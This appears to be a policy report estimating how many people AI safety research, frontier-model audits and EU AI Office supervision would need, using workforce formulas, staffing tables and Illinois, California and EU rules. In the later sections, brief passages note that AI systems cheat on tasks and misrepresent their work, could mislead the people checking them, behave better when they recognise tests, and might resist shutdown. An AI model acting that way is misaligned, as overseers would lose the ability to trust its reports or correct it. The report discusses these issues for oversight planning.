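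Whether hiring or training adds more depends on the funder's timelines. If the probabilities are 65%, 20% and 15%, closer to the AI Futures Project's view in November, hiring adds 0.38 points and training 0.30. If they are 10%, 30% and 60%, training adds 0.55 points and hiring 0.40. A funder who is unsure between these views has good reason to do some of both, especially as the last candidates chosen for each are likely to be weaker than the first.

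Zvi similarly thinks that any plan is bad if it requires more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything will be decided in 2027 and has no fallback. For a training programme, the fallback could be to keep admitting people and review the size of the intake every year. If the programme closed and the deadline turned out to be 15 years away, the field would lose graduates who could have worked for more than a decade, and it might have to rebuild the programme from nothing.

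### Moving the deadline

Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown leave out the option of giving researchers more time. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow development of the most advanced AI, and then want governments to reach an international agreement. They say companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

The researcher-year calculation gives a rough value for such a delay. A field of 600 people growing by 21% a year completes 2,400 researcher-years in three years and 3,600 in four. To do the four-year total in three years, it would need 48% more people throughout. With diminishing returns at λ = 0.5, it would need almost twice as many. Extra time is worth more when returns diminish because it adds work without requiring more people to work in parallel.

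This assumes that safety researchers keep their jobs during the delay and can still experiment on the most capable models. If a pause also stopped those experiments, researchers who depend on them would gain much less than a year.

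## Where the people for a crash programme would come from

To fit ten years of progress into three, the field would need 6,000 technical researchers from the first day, ten times as many as it has now. Only a crash programme, an emergency effort that increases staff and money many times over within months or a few years, could attempt that. Several writers have proposed one for AI safety, but they say much more about budgets, data centres and legal powers than about who would do the work.

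### What the proposals say about staff

Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) is the best-known proposal for a crash programme. The US government would compel the leading AI companies to join a public-private project and collaborate on safety research. The companies would train their riskiest models only in government-owned data centres with no connection to outside networks. Academics would get access to large models to study how the models work.

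Hammond gives no headcount. He would draw on the companies' own talent and perhaps recruit existing alignment organisations to run the research, so many of the staff would already be working on AI. He mentions new jobs mainly in interpretability, which he calls labour-intensive, and says many of the data centres would serve primarily as a "jobs program" for this work.

He notes that the original Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money, and thinks several billion would be enough to train models far beyond what companies could justify commercially. If a programme spent $24 billion over three years and each researcher cost $200,000 a year, it could employ 4,000 researchers with a tenth of the money, or 20,000 with half. The number of researchers is therefore hard to estimate from the budget alone.

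The forum essay *Manhattan project for aligned AI* imagines a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars but only dozens of top AI scientists, with many more assistants. According to the essay, even 40 highly motivated top scientists probably could not solve the problem in a few years, because conceptual work is hard to divide. It also argues that few such scientists would have joined when it was written, whatever the budget, because they did not share an understanding of the problem. That is less true now that people like Bengio and Hinton have taken up the cause, but researchers still have no agreed plan for a large workforce to carry out.

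One commenter on the essay contrasted this with the atomic bomb. According to the commenter, physicists in 1942 lacked two main numbers, the critical mass of uranium-235 and how fast they could separate it from ordinary uranium. Once they had both, they could calculate by simple division how long a bomb would take. They could then put tens of thousands of people to work on plants whose purpose was clear.

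Plans for very short timelines tend to rely on AI for most of the labour. Human researchers would focus on securing and monitoring the first AI able to replace a top researcher. That AI would then do most of the remaining safety research, perhaps completing 100 years of human work in less than a year. If that means 100 years at the field's present pace, it is 60,000 researcher-years, within the range of 40,000 to 90,000 that *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* implied. These plans usually include no headcount for the human part, although every leading company would need a full team building monitoring systems.

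### Bringing experts into government

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025), from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), considers the narrower problem of how the US government could bring in outside specialists temporarily after an AI-related emergency, such as a terrorist group using a model to design a biological weapon. The government might need them within days or weeks, because its own teams are small and overstretched. LawAI thinks that keeping hundreds of specialists on permanent staff at competitive salaries would cost too much.

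It identifies three promising hiring routes, each with a serious drawback.

| Hiring route | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The agency and the expert's employer can share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies, including the leading AI developers |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Open to people from private companies | Appointees may not do work that regular staff already do |
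| Schedule A appointment | Allows a wider range of work | No cost-sharing, and government pay is far below company pay |

Even these expedited routes often take three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months more, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive material can take from six months to over a year. If the clearance process starts only after hiring, a specialist might begin work on that material 9 to 18 months after the agency first makes contact. That would use up a quarter to a half of a three-year deadline.

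Many AI experts in the United States could not get a security clearance because they are not citizens. Others hold shares or stock options in AI companies and may not want to sell them for a job that lasts a few months. Past drug use could disqualify some candidates or discourage them from applying.

LawAI's most ambitious remedy is a national reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts in advance, train them together, and call them up in an emergency with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. This would remove most of the delay but not add anyone to the field. LawAI expects employers to resist lending staff during a crisis, when they need the same expertise themselves. A reservist called up from a laboratory's safety team might leave an equally urgent job. LawAI's summary doesn't propose a size for the corps, and an emergency force would in any case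 differ from a research programme lasting several years.

### Reassigning staff inside the laboratories

AI companies can move their own people much faster. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April, nearly four months before Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside computer systems. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers switched from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

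The engineers tightened controls on the systems that hold Anthropic's models and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. They already worked for the company, so it didn't have to recruit them and presumably had to teach them little about its systems.

But the move was temporary. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers spent an average of three months on it, they contributed about 38 person-years. Nearly all of the work was engineering the company already knew how to do, so it doesn't show that product engineers could quickly become alignment researchers. Anthropic says the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, which is where the incidents it reported in July took place.

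Capabilities researchers are a more promising source for technical safety work. They know how to run experiments on large models, and moving them would also slow capabilities research. The leading companies employ thousands of them but are unlikely to release many while competitors keep theirs, so a large transfer would probably require an agreement between companies or pressure from government.

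### Hiring consultancies

IT consulting firms have very large workforces, and funders could buy their employees' time without persuading anyone to change jobs. *How much technical talent is there?* is an attempt to estimate how many of these employees could do machine-learning research. The team looked for firms through personal contacts, web searches, a business database, and the affiliations listed on research papers. After removing duplicates and very small or new companies, they screened 2,121 firms and kept 403 that offered machine-learning consulting. These had about 3.27 million employees on LinkedIn.

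The team then used keyword filters and language models to judge employees' LinkedIn profiles. Their central estimate is 1,121 people with strong research skills, or about one employee in 2,900, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165 people. They found nobody suitable at 126 of the firms. The 20 largest firms, each with at least 10,000 employees, had about 400 suitable people in total, as did the 76 firms with 100 to 999 employees, where a funder would have far fewer profiles to search.

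The wide interval is justified because suitable people are so rare. In tests against human ratings, the final method recognised 79% of them and correctly rejected 92.6% of everyone else. If it were applied to all 3.27 million employees without correction, it would pick out about 900 suitable people and wrongly include 240,000 others. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the statistical model that corrects for such errors. The method can also miss people. When the team tried it on Anthropic, it found only nine machine-learning researchers among 2,000 employees, partly because the settings were designed for consultancies.

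A practical trial gave more direct evidence. The team approached 97 companies, 57 of which were outside the sample of 403. Twenty applied and eight took part. Each had three days to write code that makes a model forget selected information in stages, then add it to an existing set of tests. Three companies scored above 90% and received a full recommendation for technical safety work. Two more received a conditional recommendation, and three failed. Prices ranged from $45 to $350 an hour, except at two companies that worked for free. At 2,000 hours a year, those rates would come to $90,000 to $700,000 per person.

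Five successes from 97 approaches is a low yield, though many companies never replied and some may have been busy. The trial doesn't show how many staff each successful company could provide. Smaller companies often said they lacked capacity, while larger ones wanted a minimum contract size.

Even the good companies preferred an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the goals and take responsibility for the research direction. If each vision holder could direct five consultants, employing all 1,121 consultants would take about 220 vision holders, more than a third of McAleese's estimate of the technical field. Consultancies could therefore supply people to do research, but using them would increase the demand for experienced people to lead it.

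### Why extra people can delay a project

In 1975 Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which is known as Brooks's law. New people have to learn about the project from colleagues who would otherwise be finishing it.

Suppose 20 people are working on a safety test and a manager adds 20 more. For the first three months, the newcomers produce nothing and each takes up half of an experienced person's time. After that, everyone is equally productive. The example ignores the extra coordination a larger team needs, which would reduce the team's output.

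| Work left | Time with the original 20 | Time with 20 newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| 60 person-months | 3 months | 3.75 months |
| 90 person-months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 240 person-months | 12 months | 8.25 months |

Adding 20 people to a project a year before its planned finish saves almost four months, but adding them three months before the finish delays it by three weeks. A company that adds staff in the last weeks before releasing a model could easily slow down its own safety tests.

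Brooks was writing about adding people to a single project, and a research field contains many projects. A crash programme could set up new teams on separate problems without interrupting existing ones, provided it had people to lead them. Adding people also slows a project less when they need little training, as was presumably true of Anthropic's product engineers.

### How far the human sources go

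The table compares the main sources of people. Many individuals belong in more than one row. For example, an outside expert whom the government recruits might already work on safety at a laboratory.

| Source | Size | Time before they are useful | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff moved within laboratories | 150 in one move at Anthropic; thousands of researchers at the leading companies | Weeks for familiar work, longer for research | Companies want them back on products |
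| Consultancies | About 1,100 (252 to 3,165) | Weeks to months | Need senior researchers to direct them |
| Outside experts in US government | No estimate | 3 to 6 months, plus any clearance | Most already have jobs in the field |
| Graduates of safety fellowships | 2,000 to 2,500 in 2026 | Months to two years | Many were already in the field or do not stay |

If the four laboratories in Olson's count each moved 150 people to safety research, and consultancies released a fifth of their suitable staff, the technical field would grow by about 820 people to 1,400. Reaching 6,000 would take another 4,600.

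If a funder instead hired all 1,121 consultants, the gap would still be about 4,300 people, equal to nearly two-fifths of the staff of those four laboratories. A human crash programme on this scale is hard to imagine unless the AI companies moved a large part of their workforce to safety work.

### How many AI researchers there could be

AI could supply far more labour than any of these sources. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one developer's computers could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million top human researchers. Their co-authors include Bengio, Hinton and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

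The calculation is a single division:

effective workforce = tokens generated per day ÷ tokens per researcher-day

Language models read and write text in short pieces called tokens. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which stand in for one day of human work. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

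The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than present systems. It also counts all of the developer's computing power for running models, leaving none for customers or capabilities research. The last column of the table shows the result if safety received 1% of that computing power, close to the share OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly got.

| Tokens per researcher-day | Workforce using all the compute | Workforce using 1% for safety |
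|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 200 million | 2 million |
| 500,000 | 20 million | 200,000 |
| 5 million | 2 million | 20,000 |

If an expert-level AI also cost ten times as much to run, the lowest figure would fall from 20,000 to 2,000. Plausible assumptions therefore put the number anywhere from a few times to several thousand times the size of the present technical field, which makes it by far the most uncertain quantity in the forecast.

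Adding 20,000 AI researchers to 600 people would make the workforce 34 times as large, but at λ = 0.5 research would be only about six times as fast. Some experiments also need training runs that can take three months or more, however many researchers there are. Chan and colleagues add that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

AI systems already do some of this work. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. The best systems can complete AI research tasks that take a person hours to days, a range that includes the three-day consultancy trial. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 failed that trial in all 16 attempts in 2025, scoring 30 to 40%. Newer models might well pass. AI systems still sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, so people have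 to check their work.

### Whether AI labour means fewer people or more

This evidence could mean that the field will need far fewer human researchers. A few experienced people could choose the questions and leave AI to write the code and run the experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI already completes 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March 2026.

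On the opposite reading, research that is easier to produce creates more work for people who can judge it. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*) told groups of AI agents to make progress in several scientific fields and gave them no ideas. Within weeks the agents had written notes, paper drafts and formal proofs that the two researchers expect will take months to review. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent over a quarter of that time checking its output.

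Anthropic had a similar problem in the spring of 2026 with training environments, the tasks on which it trains its models. It was creating them faster than it could vet them, so flaws accumulated. Its software flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case. Anthropic stopped all changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. More reviewers might have helped, but only if they were careful, because some reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

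The number of people needed depends on how much research the field wants and how long each result takes to check. Suppose the field has 600 researchers, and each result takes one of them nine weeks to produce and one week to check. If AI did all the production, 60 people could check as many results as the field produces today. Ten times as many results would require 600 people, and 50 times as many would require 3,000. If checking took three weeks per result, all three staffing figures would triple.

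Safety results may be especially slow to check. A computer can verify each step of a formal proof, as it did for some of Gusev and Bernal Neira's results, but no comparable check exists for the claim that a much more capable AI will behave well. The AI that did the research might also have reasons to mislead the people checking it. Other AI systems could help them, but Chan and colleagues say that relying on AI for oversight is an unsolved problem. They also warn that people who take little part in AI research could lose the skills to notice mistakes.

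Both readings can be true if the field needs fewer people to run experiments and more to choose questions and judge answers. A crash programme would then depend on senior researchers, whom employers already find hardest to recruit. Expanding beginners' courses would not produce them quickly.

Scenario tables for a crash programme sometimes give figures such as 10,000 to 30,000 researchers, based on assumed multipliers. Those figures are about 9 to 27 times McAleese's total of 1,100 for the present field, but the available evidence doesn't establish that safety needs either multiple or that enough suitable people exist. An assumption about AI can change the result just as much. If AI let each person do the work of ten, 1,000 to 3,000 people could replace the 10,000 to 30,000, and the lower figure is slightly smaller than the present field.

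## How many evaluators and auditors the new rules imply

Headcounts for a crash programme rest on assumed multipliers because nobody can list all the tasks in a research programme. Outside reviews of AI companies are easier to plan. New laws and company promises call for a limited number of them each year, so a planner can make a bottom-up staffing estimate by multiplying the number of reviews by the labour each one takes:

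staff = (D × R × P) ÷ W + E

D is the number of developers covered, R is the number of reviews each has per year, P is the person-days per review, W is the number of days per year one person can spend on reviews, and E is the number of evaluators stationed permanently at developers. If ten developers each have two reviews a year and each review takes 100 person-days, the reviews require 2,000 person-days, or ten people at 200 days each. For several kinds of review, the planner calculates D × R × P for each kind and adds the results.

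### The rules that create the work

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audit rule in its law, SB 315, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenues above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, these companies must each hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow the law's requirements for managing catastrophic risk. Similar laws in California and New York don't require audits.

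California passed two further laws in September 2026, but neither requires developers to be audited. Under SB 813, a state agency must set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. No developer has to hire one under the final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), and Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary.

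Earlier drafts of SB 813 gave developers a stronger reason to pay for an assessment. In the first AI version, certification was a defence against lawsuits over harm caused by a model. A later version instead had courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, though the injured person could rebut this. Under the final law, an audit is merely relevant evidence, so demand for assessments will probably be lower.

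The other California law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, only auditors registered with the state may check an AI company's internal controls for compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A developer that commissions a single audit for both Illinois and California will probably need a registered auditor from then on.

The earliest deadline comes from a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The one-page accord commits each company to several layers of checks, including an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether its controls and monitoring work. It sets no common testing method and names no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House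 announced on 3 December that the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire their auditors and form internal teams to monitor model safety by the end of the year. These teams will compete with the auditors for staff.

The news agency ANI reported in September that Anthropic had promised to accept embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company on a continuing basis, and that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators are the E in the formula because their number depends on how many posts there are, not on how many reviews take place.

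### What an Illinois audit involves

The number of person-days per audit depends on what the auditor has to check. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of SB 315 before it became law, lists this in fair detail. A developer must publish a framework covering ten topics, such as how it decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also publish a report with each new model, and normally send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models. The auditor checks all of this, examines the company's internal controls, and writes a report.

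The table turns the list into a rough work plan. The person-days are assumptions.

| Part of the audit | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Ten topics in the framework, at 10 days each | 100 |
| Reports on new models | 30 |
| Four summaries of internal risks, at 5 days each | 20 |
| Internal controls | 30 |
| Writing the audit report | 20 |
| **Total** | **200** |

This plan covers documents and interviews. An auditor following it would confirm that a company had tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons and had acted on the result, but would not repeat the test or try to defeat the safeguards. The law is unclear on whether an audit must include either step. It requires the auditor to have competence in the safety of frontier models, which suggests that an audit involves more than paperwork, but the auditor's main task is to report whether the developer has "substantially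 complied".

A more demanding audit would test the safeguards themselves. The law defines catastrophic risk through three kinds of model behaviour: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes committed without human oversight, and escape from human control. If testing safeguards against each took 600 person-days, the audit would grow from 200 to 2,000 person-days.

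### A low and a high case

Evaluators usually don't publish how much staff time their tests took, so the person-days for testing a new model are also assumptions. The low case assumes that one audit satisfies both the Illinois rules and the accord. The high case assumes that the six signatories each pay for two separate audits, and that the Illinois rules also cover nine other companies.

| Input | Low | High | Basis |
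|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered by Illinois | 6 | 15 | Assumed |
| Illinois audits per developer per year | 1 | 1 | Illinois law |
| Person-days per audit | 200 | 2,000 | Assumed, as above |
| Separate audits under the accord | 0 | 6 | Six signatories; separate audits assumed |
| New models tested per developer per year | 2 | 6 | Assumed |
| Person-days per model tested | 100 | 400 | Assumed |
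| Days per person per year spent on reviews | 200 | 160 | Assumed |
| Developers with embedded evaluators | 2 | 6 | Two have pledged; six assumed |
| Embedded evaluators at each | 3 | 10 | Assumed |

In the low figure for developers, all six signatories are counted as covered by Illinois's rules. Nvidia might not be, because it mainly sells chips, but it would need an auditor under the accord anyway. The high case has fewer working days per auditor because auditors also train, travel and wait between jobs.

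| Staff needed | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | 6 | 188 |
| Separate audits under the accord | 0 | 75 |
| Tests of new models | 6 | 225 |
| Embedded evaluators | 6 | 60 |
| **Total** | **18** | **548** |

Though few of the inputs differ by more than a factor of four, the high total is 30 times the low one because the inputs are multiplied together. For tests of new models, the high case has 2.5 times as many developers, three times as many models per developer, four times as many person-days per model and a working year four-fifths as long. These differences raise the staff needed from 6 to 225.

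Neither case includes the companies' own safety staff, or the managers, lawyers and security specialists an auditing firm also needs. The firm needs security specialists because its evaluators may have access to unreleased models. Under SB 813, California can consider a cybersecurity lapse grounds for withdrawing an organisation's designation.

The estimate also assumes the work is spread evenly over the year. If every developer wanted its Illinois audit in the same three months, the high case would require 750 people instead of 188, because each auditor would have only 40 days for the work. Financial auditors have the same problem because many companies end their accounting year in December.

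### A check against financial audits

Financial auditing gives some idea of how much labour a mature audit can take. The largest US technology companies pay their auditors tens of millions of dollars a year. On the rough assumptions of a $20 million to $60 million fee and a rate of $250 an hour, an audit takes 80,000 to 240,000 hours, or 10,000 to 30,000 person-days. That is 5 to 15 times the 2,000 person-days in the high case.

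If AI audits of the six signatories became as large, they alone would require 375 to 1,125 people, each working 160 days a year. For a company near the Illinois threshold of $500 million in revenue, a $2 million fee would buy about 1,000 person-days, which is between the low and high assumptions.

So 2,000 person-days is not extravagant by the standards of financial auditing. But financial auditors check accounts from subsidiaries in dozens of countries and sample from millions of transactions. An AI developer has one safety framework and perhaps a handful of frontier models, so its audit should involve much less repetitive checking. An AI audit as large as a financial one would probably have to include a lot of technical testing.

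The comparison is less useful for judging what kind of people are needed. Financial auditors follow procedures that their profession has refined for decades, so junior staff can do much of the work. AI auditors have few such procedures, and AB 1405 requires them to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

### Who could do the work

In his 2025 headcount, McAleese put METR at 31 FTEs, Apollo Research at 19 and the technical staff of the UK's AI Security Institute at 50. All three have probably grown since. The institute is a government body with its own programme, so a company looking for an auditor would mostly have to choose a private one. METR and Apollo had 50 people between them, and another five organisations that McAleese classed under AI security had 21.

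These groups also do research, and few of their staff could move to audits full time. If 25 of the 50 people at METR and Apollo moved, they could cover the low case with seven to spare. The high case would need 22 times as many people.

Accounting firms could supply some of the rest. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting its rules on independence and the contents of audit reports. The Illinois bill lets an auditor show competence through experience "employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore run the audit, have its own staff check the documents, and hire a specialist group to do the testing.

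This arrangement would help most in the low case, where the fewest people are needed, because accountants could do nearly all of the work on the six audits. In the high case, documents and interviews would still take 200 person-days per audit, or about 26 people for 21 audits. The other 236 people would have to be able to test safeguards. Including the model testers and embedded evaluators, the high case would require more than 500 technical specialists, about ten times the combined staff of METR and Apollo in McAleese's count.

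IT consultancies are another possible source, though they too would need senior researchers to direct them.

### What changes the total most

The next table changes one assumption in the low case at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Change to the low case | Total staff |
|---|---|
| No change | 18 |
| Auditors test safeguards (2,000 person-days per audit) | 72 |
| Six companies have ten embedded evaluators each | 72 |
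| Illinois covers 15 developers | 36 |
| Testing a new model takes 400 person-days | 36 |
| Each developer releases six models a year | 30 |
| The accord requires a separate audit | 24 |
| Each person spends 160 days a year on reviews | 21 |

#### Scope

The scope of the audit and the number of embedded evaluators affect the estimate most, and companies have considerable influence over both. A developer chooses its auditor and negotiates the contract. At $2,000 a day, the 200-day audit costs $400,000 and the 2,000-day audit costs $4 million. According to Morrison Foerster, the Illinois attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that cared only about cost would have little reason to buy the larger audit.

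Publicity may have the opposite effect. Developers must publish a summary of each audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must describe the auditor's methods, so researchers and journalists could compare a thorough audit with a superficial one. The Illinois General Assembly's text also requires the report to list the people who took part. If developers don't redact these lists, the first reports will show how many people an audit takes, and planners could replace the guesses for P with actual figures.

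A future federal law could also change the number of audits. Illinois will accept compliance with equivalent federal rules in place of its own, but only if those rules require independent audits. A developer would then have one audit instead of two. The accord is unlikely to qualify because it is voluntary.

#### Release frequency

Each new model creates work for both auditors and testers, and developers partly decide what counts as new. The Illinois law requires a new report when a company releases a "substantially modified version" of a model, but the company's own framework explains how it decides whether a change is substantial. A company that updates its model every month might report two new models a year or twelve. In the low case, testing twelve models a year at every developer instead of two would take 36 people instead of 6.

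Neither Illinois nor California requires companies to have outsiders test each new model before release. Illinois requires a company to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess risks, and to state in its report on each model how far they were involved. The 225 people who test new models in the high case would therefore depend mostly on voluntary contracts, which companies could cancel in a bad year.

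#### Automation

Testing new models is the easiest part of the work to automate, because an evaluator can run the same test on every model. If software cut the labour for each test by three-quarters, the 225 testers in the high case would fall to 56 and the total to about 380. But developers may have more versions of their models tested when each test takes less labour. If each developer had four times as many versions tested, the evaluators would need all 225 testers again.

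Automation saves less labor in audits. An auditor can have an AI system read thousands of internal documents, but a person still has to interview the staff, judge whether a departure from the framework matters, and sign the report. The company may also limit the use of these tools. Under the Illinois text, a developer can require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

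### Rules on independence

A person can be qualified to audit frontier developers but barred from auditing a particular one. In Illinois, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The text of California's AB 1405 published by CalMatters also bars registered auditors from evaluating their own work. An evaluation group that designed a company's dangerous-capability tests could not later audit them as an independent reviewer, unless the separate rules for accountants applied to it.

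Independence rules are awkward for a small field because the people who know most about a developer's safeguards have often worked there or advised it. AB 1405 bars an auditing firm from assigning someone to audit a company where, in the previous 12 months, they had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. This removes little capacity if the firm has several clients, because a former OpenAI employee can spend the year auditing Google. Shares may cause more trouble, because many former employees of AI companies own some and the Illinois text doesn't specify whether an individual auditor's shares count as a financial interest of the firm.

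Ties between whole organisations are more serious. Suppose five firms can do the technical work and each has a 50% chance of a disqualifying tie to any given developer. The developer then has a 3% chance of finding no eligible firm and a 16% chance of finding only one. With only one, it would have to accept that firm's price and schedule, and it could not replace an auditor who did poor work. With ten firms, the chance of finding at most one eligible firm would fall from 19% to about 1%. Dividing the same number of specialists among more firms would reduce this risk, but each firm would need its own managers and security.

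The rules also affect how many evaluators leave. An early version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. Developers can therefore recruit people who have just audited them, and can probably pay them more than auditing firms do. If a fifth of the evaluators in the high case left each year, auditing firms would have to hire about 110 people annually to stay the same size.

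Embedded evaluators may find it hardest to stay independent. They see far more than a yearly auditor does, but they spend every day with the people whose work they judge. Moving them between companies every year or two would reduce this problem but lose some of what they had learned about each company.

### Inventing the tests

The formula works for labour that grows with the number of reviews. The work of inventing the tests that evaluators run doesn't grow in the same way, since one published method can serve every developer.

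A planner can add the research needed to invent tests as a separate number. If each of the three kinds of behaviour in the Illinois definition needs its own team of 10 to 40 researchers, this work would take 30 to 120 people. Thirty people would be more than the entire low case, and 120 would be about a fifth of the high case. If the number of developers doubled, auditing would take roughly twice as many people, but the research teams could stay the same size.

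The research also has to continue, because new models can pass old tests so easily that the results no longer distinguish between them, or can behave better when they recognise a test. Test designers have little published work to build on, because few safety papers deal with dangerous capabilities or deceptive behaviour.

An audit can be legal even when no good test exists. AB 1405 requires auditors to describe anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess and any important gaps in their evidence. An auditor could report that nobody knows how to check whether a model would resist shutdown, and the company would still have had its audit. Hiring more auditors would not supply the missing test.

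The same few experts may also have to help write the standards. SB 813 requires California to set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Organisations that want the state's designation must propose their own tests and metrics. The companies that signed the accord have promised to meet regularly to agree on best practices. These meetings take evaluators away from testing, though a good common standard would let less experienced people do more of the work.

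None of these rules directly funds the research. A developer pays for its own audit, but a firm that spends years inventing a test may see competitors copy it once the method is published. Keeping the method secret would protect the investment but leave other auditors with worse tests. Philanthropic funders and governments are better placed to pay for tests that everyone can use, so a planner should include the researchers who develop those tests in the funders' and governments' budgets, even if audit fees cover all the routine work.

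## How many people regulators need

Audit fees can fund private evaluators, but a public authority needs its own people to investigate companies and enforce the law. Planners can also make a bottom-up estimate of how many people it needs. The European Union is a good place to test this method because its executive, the European Commission, published a staffing estimate when it proposed the AI Act and has since had to hire people to enforce it.

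### The estimate of 2021

The Commission expected EU bodies to need ten full-time staff. The financial statement in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)206* (2024) assigns five to the Commission, to prepare 13 to 16 meetings, draft reports, update the list of high-risk uses of AI and keep in touch with national authorities. It assigns the other five to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which is responsible for AI systems that EU institutions develop themselves. The Commission also expected each member state to need 1 to 25 full-time equivalents, depending on which authorities it already had, or 27 to 675 across all 27 countries.

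The Commission's 2021 estimate of five people proved too low mainly because its list of tasks changed. Five may have been enough for the tasks listed then, but those didn't include supervising general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and legislators added rules for such models before passing the Act in 2024. By then the Commission was planning an AI Office with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*.

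### Staff and powers at the AI Office

Many of the office's staff work outside enforcement. The European Commission lists six units, including one for robotics and one for AI in health. A Commission official put the office at about 145 people in summer 2026, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The two units that enforce the Act, one for regulation and compliance and one for the safety of the most advanced models, have 71 staff in total, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

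Counts of the safety unit alone differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) gives about 40. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

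Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, request access to the models and test them. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also interview company staff and bar a product from the EU market, according to WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

The office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training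 data.

WTOP News reported in July that 38 more staff were on the way, and Politis expects about 40 new posts in the two enforcement units during 2027. These are probably the same posts, because the European Commission also requested 38 new staff in its proposal to amend the AI Act, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The Commission estimated that the office's new tasks would take 53 FTEs and planned to cover the other 15 by moving existing staff.

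Those tasks mostly concern products built on AI models. The office now supervises products whose maker also developed the underlying model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, so not all the new staff will join the team that assesses the models. It is also hard to check whether 53 is the right number, because the Commission described the work in detail, from reading source code to handling complaints, but didn't estimate how many products the office would supervise or how long each task would take.

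The posts may be hard to fill. The proposal budgets about €4.9 million for 48 contract staff and seconded national experts in 2027, or roughly €101,000 each. Dagens PS blames the EU's rigid pay scales for slow recruitment. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that at least two people had left for the UK's AI Security Institute, which started with more than twice the AI Office's funding.

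### What model supervision might take

The think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have*. The table gives a simple work plan for comparison. Its numbers are assumptions, except for the 30 companies, which roughly match the first round of requests.

| Task | Number a year | Person-days each | Staff, at 200 days each |
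|---|---|---|---|
| Reading safety documents for new models | 20 | 40 | 4 |
| Testing a model independently | 10 | 400 | 20 |
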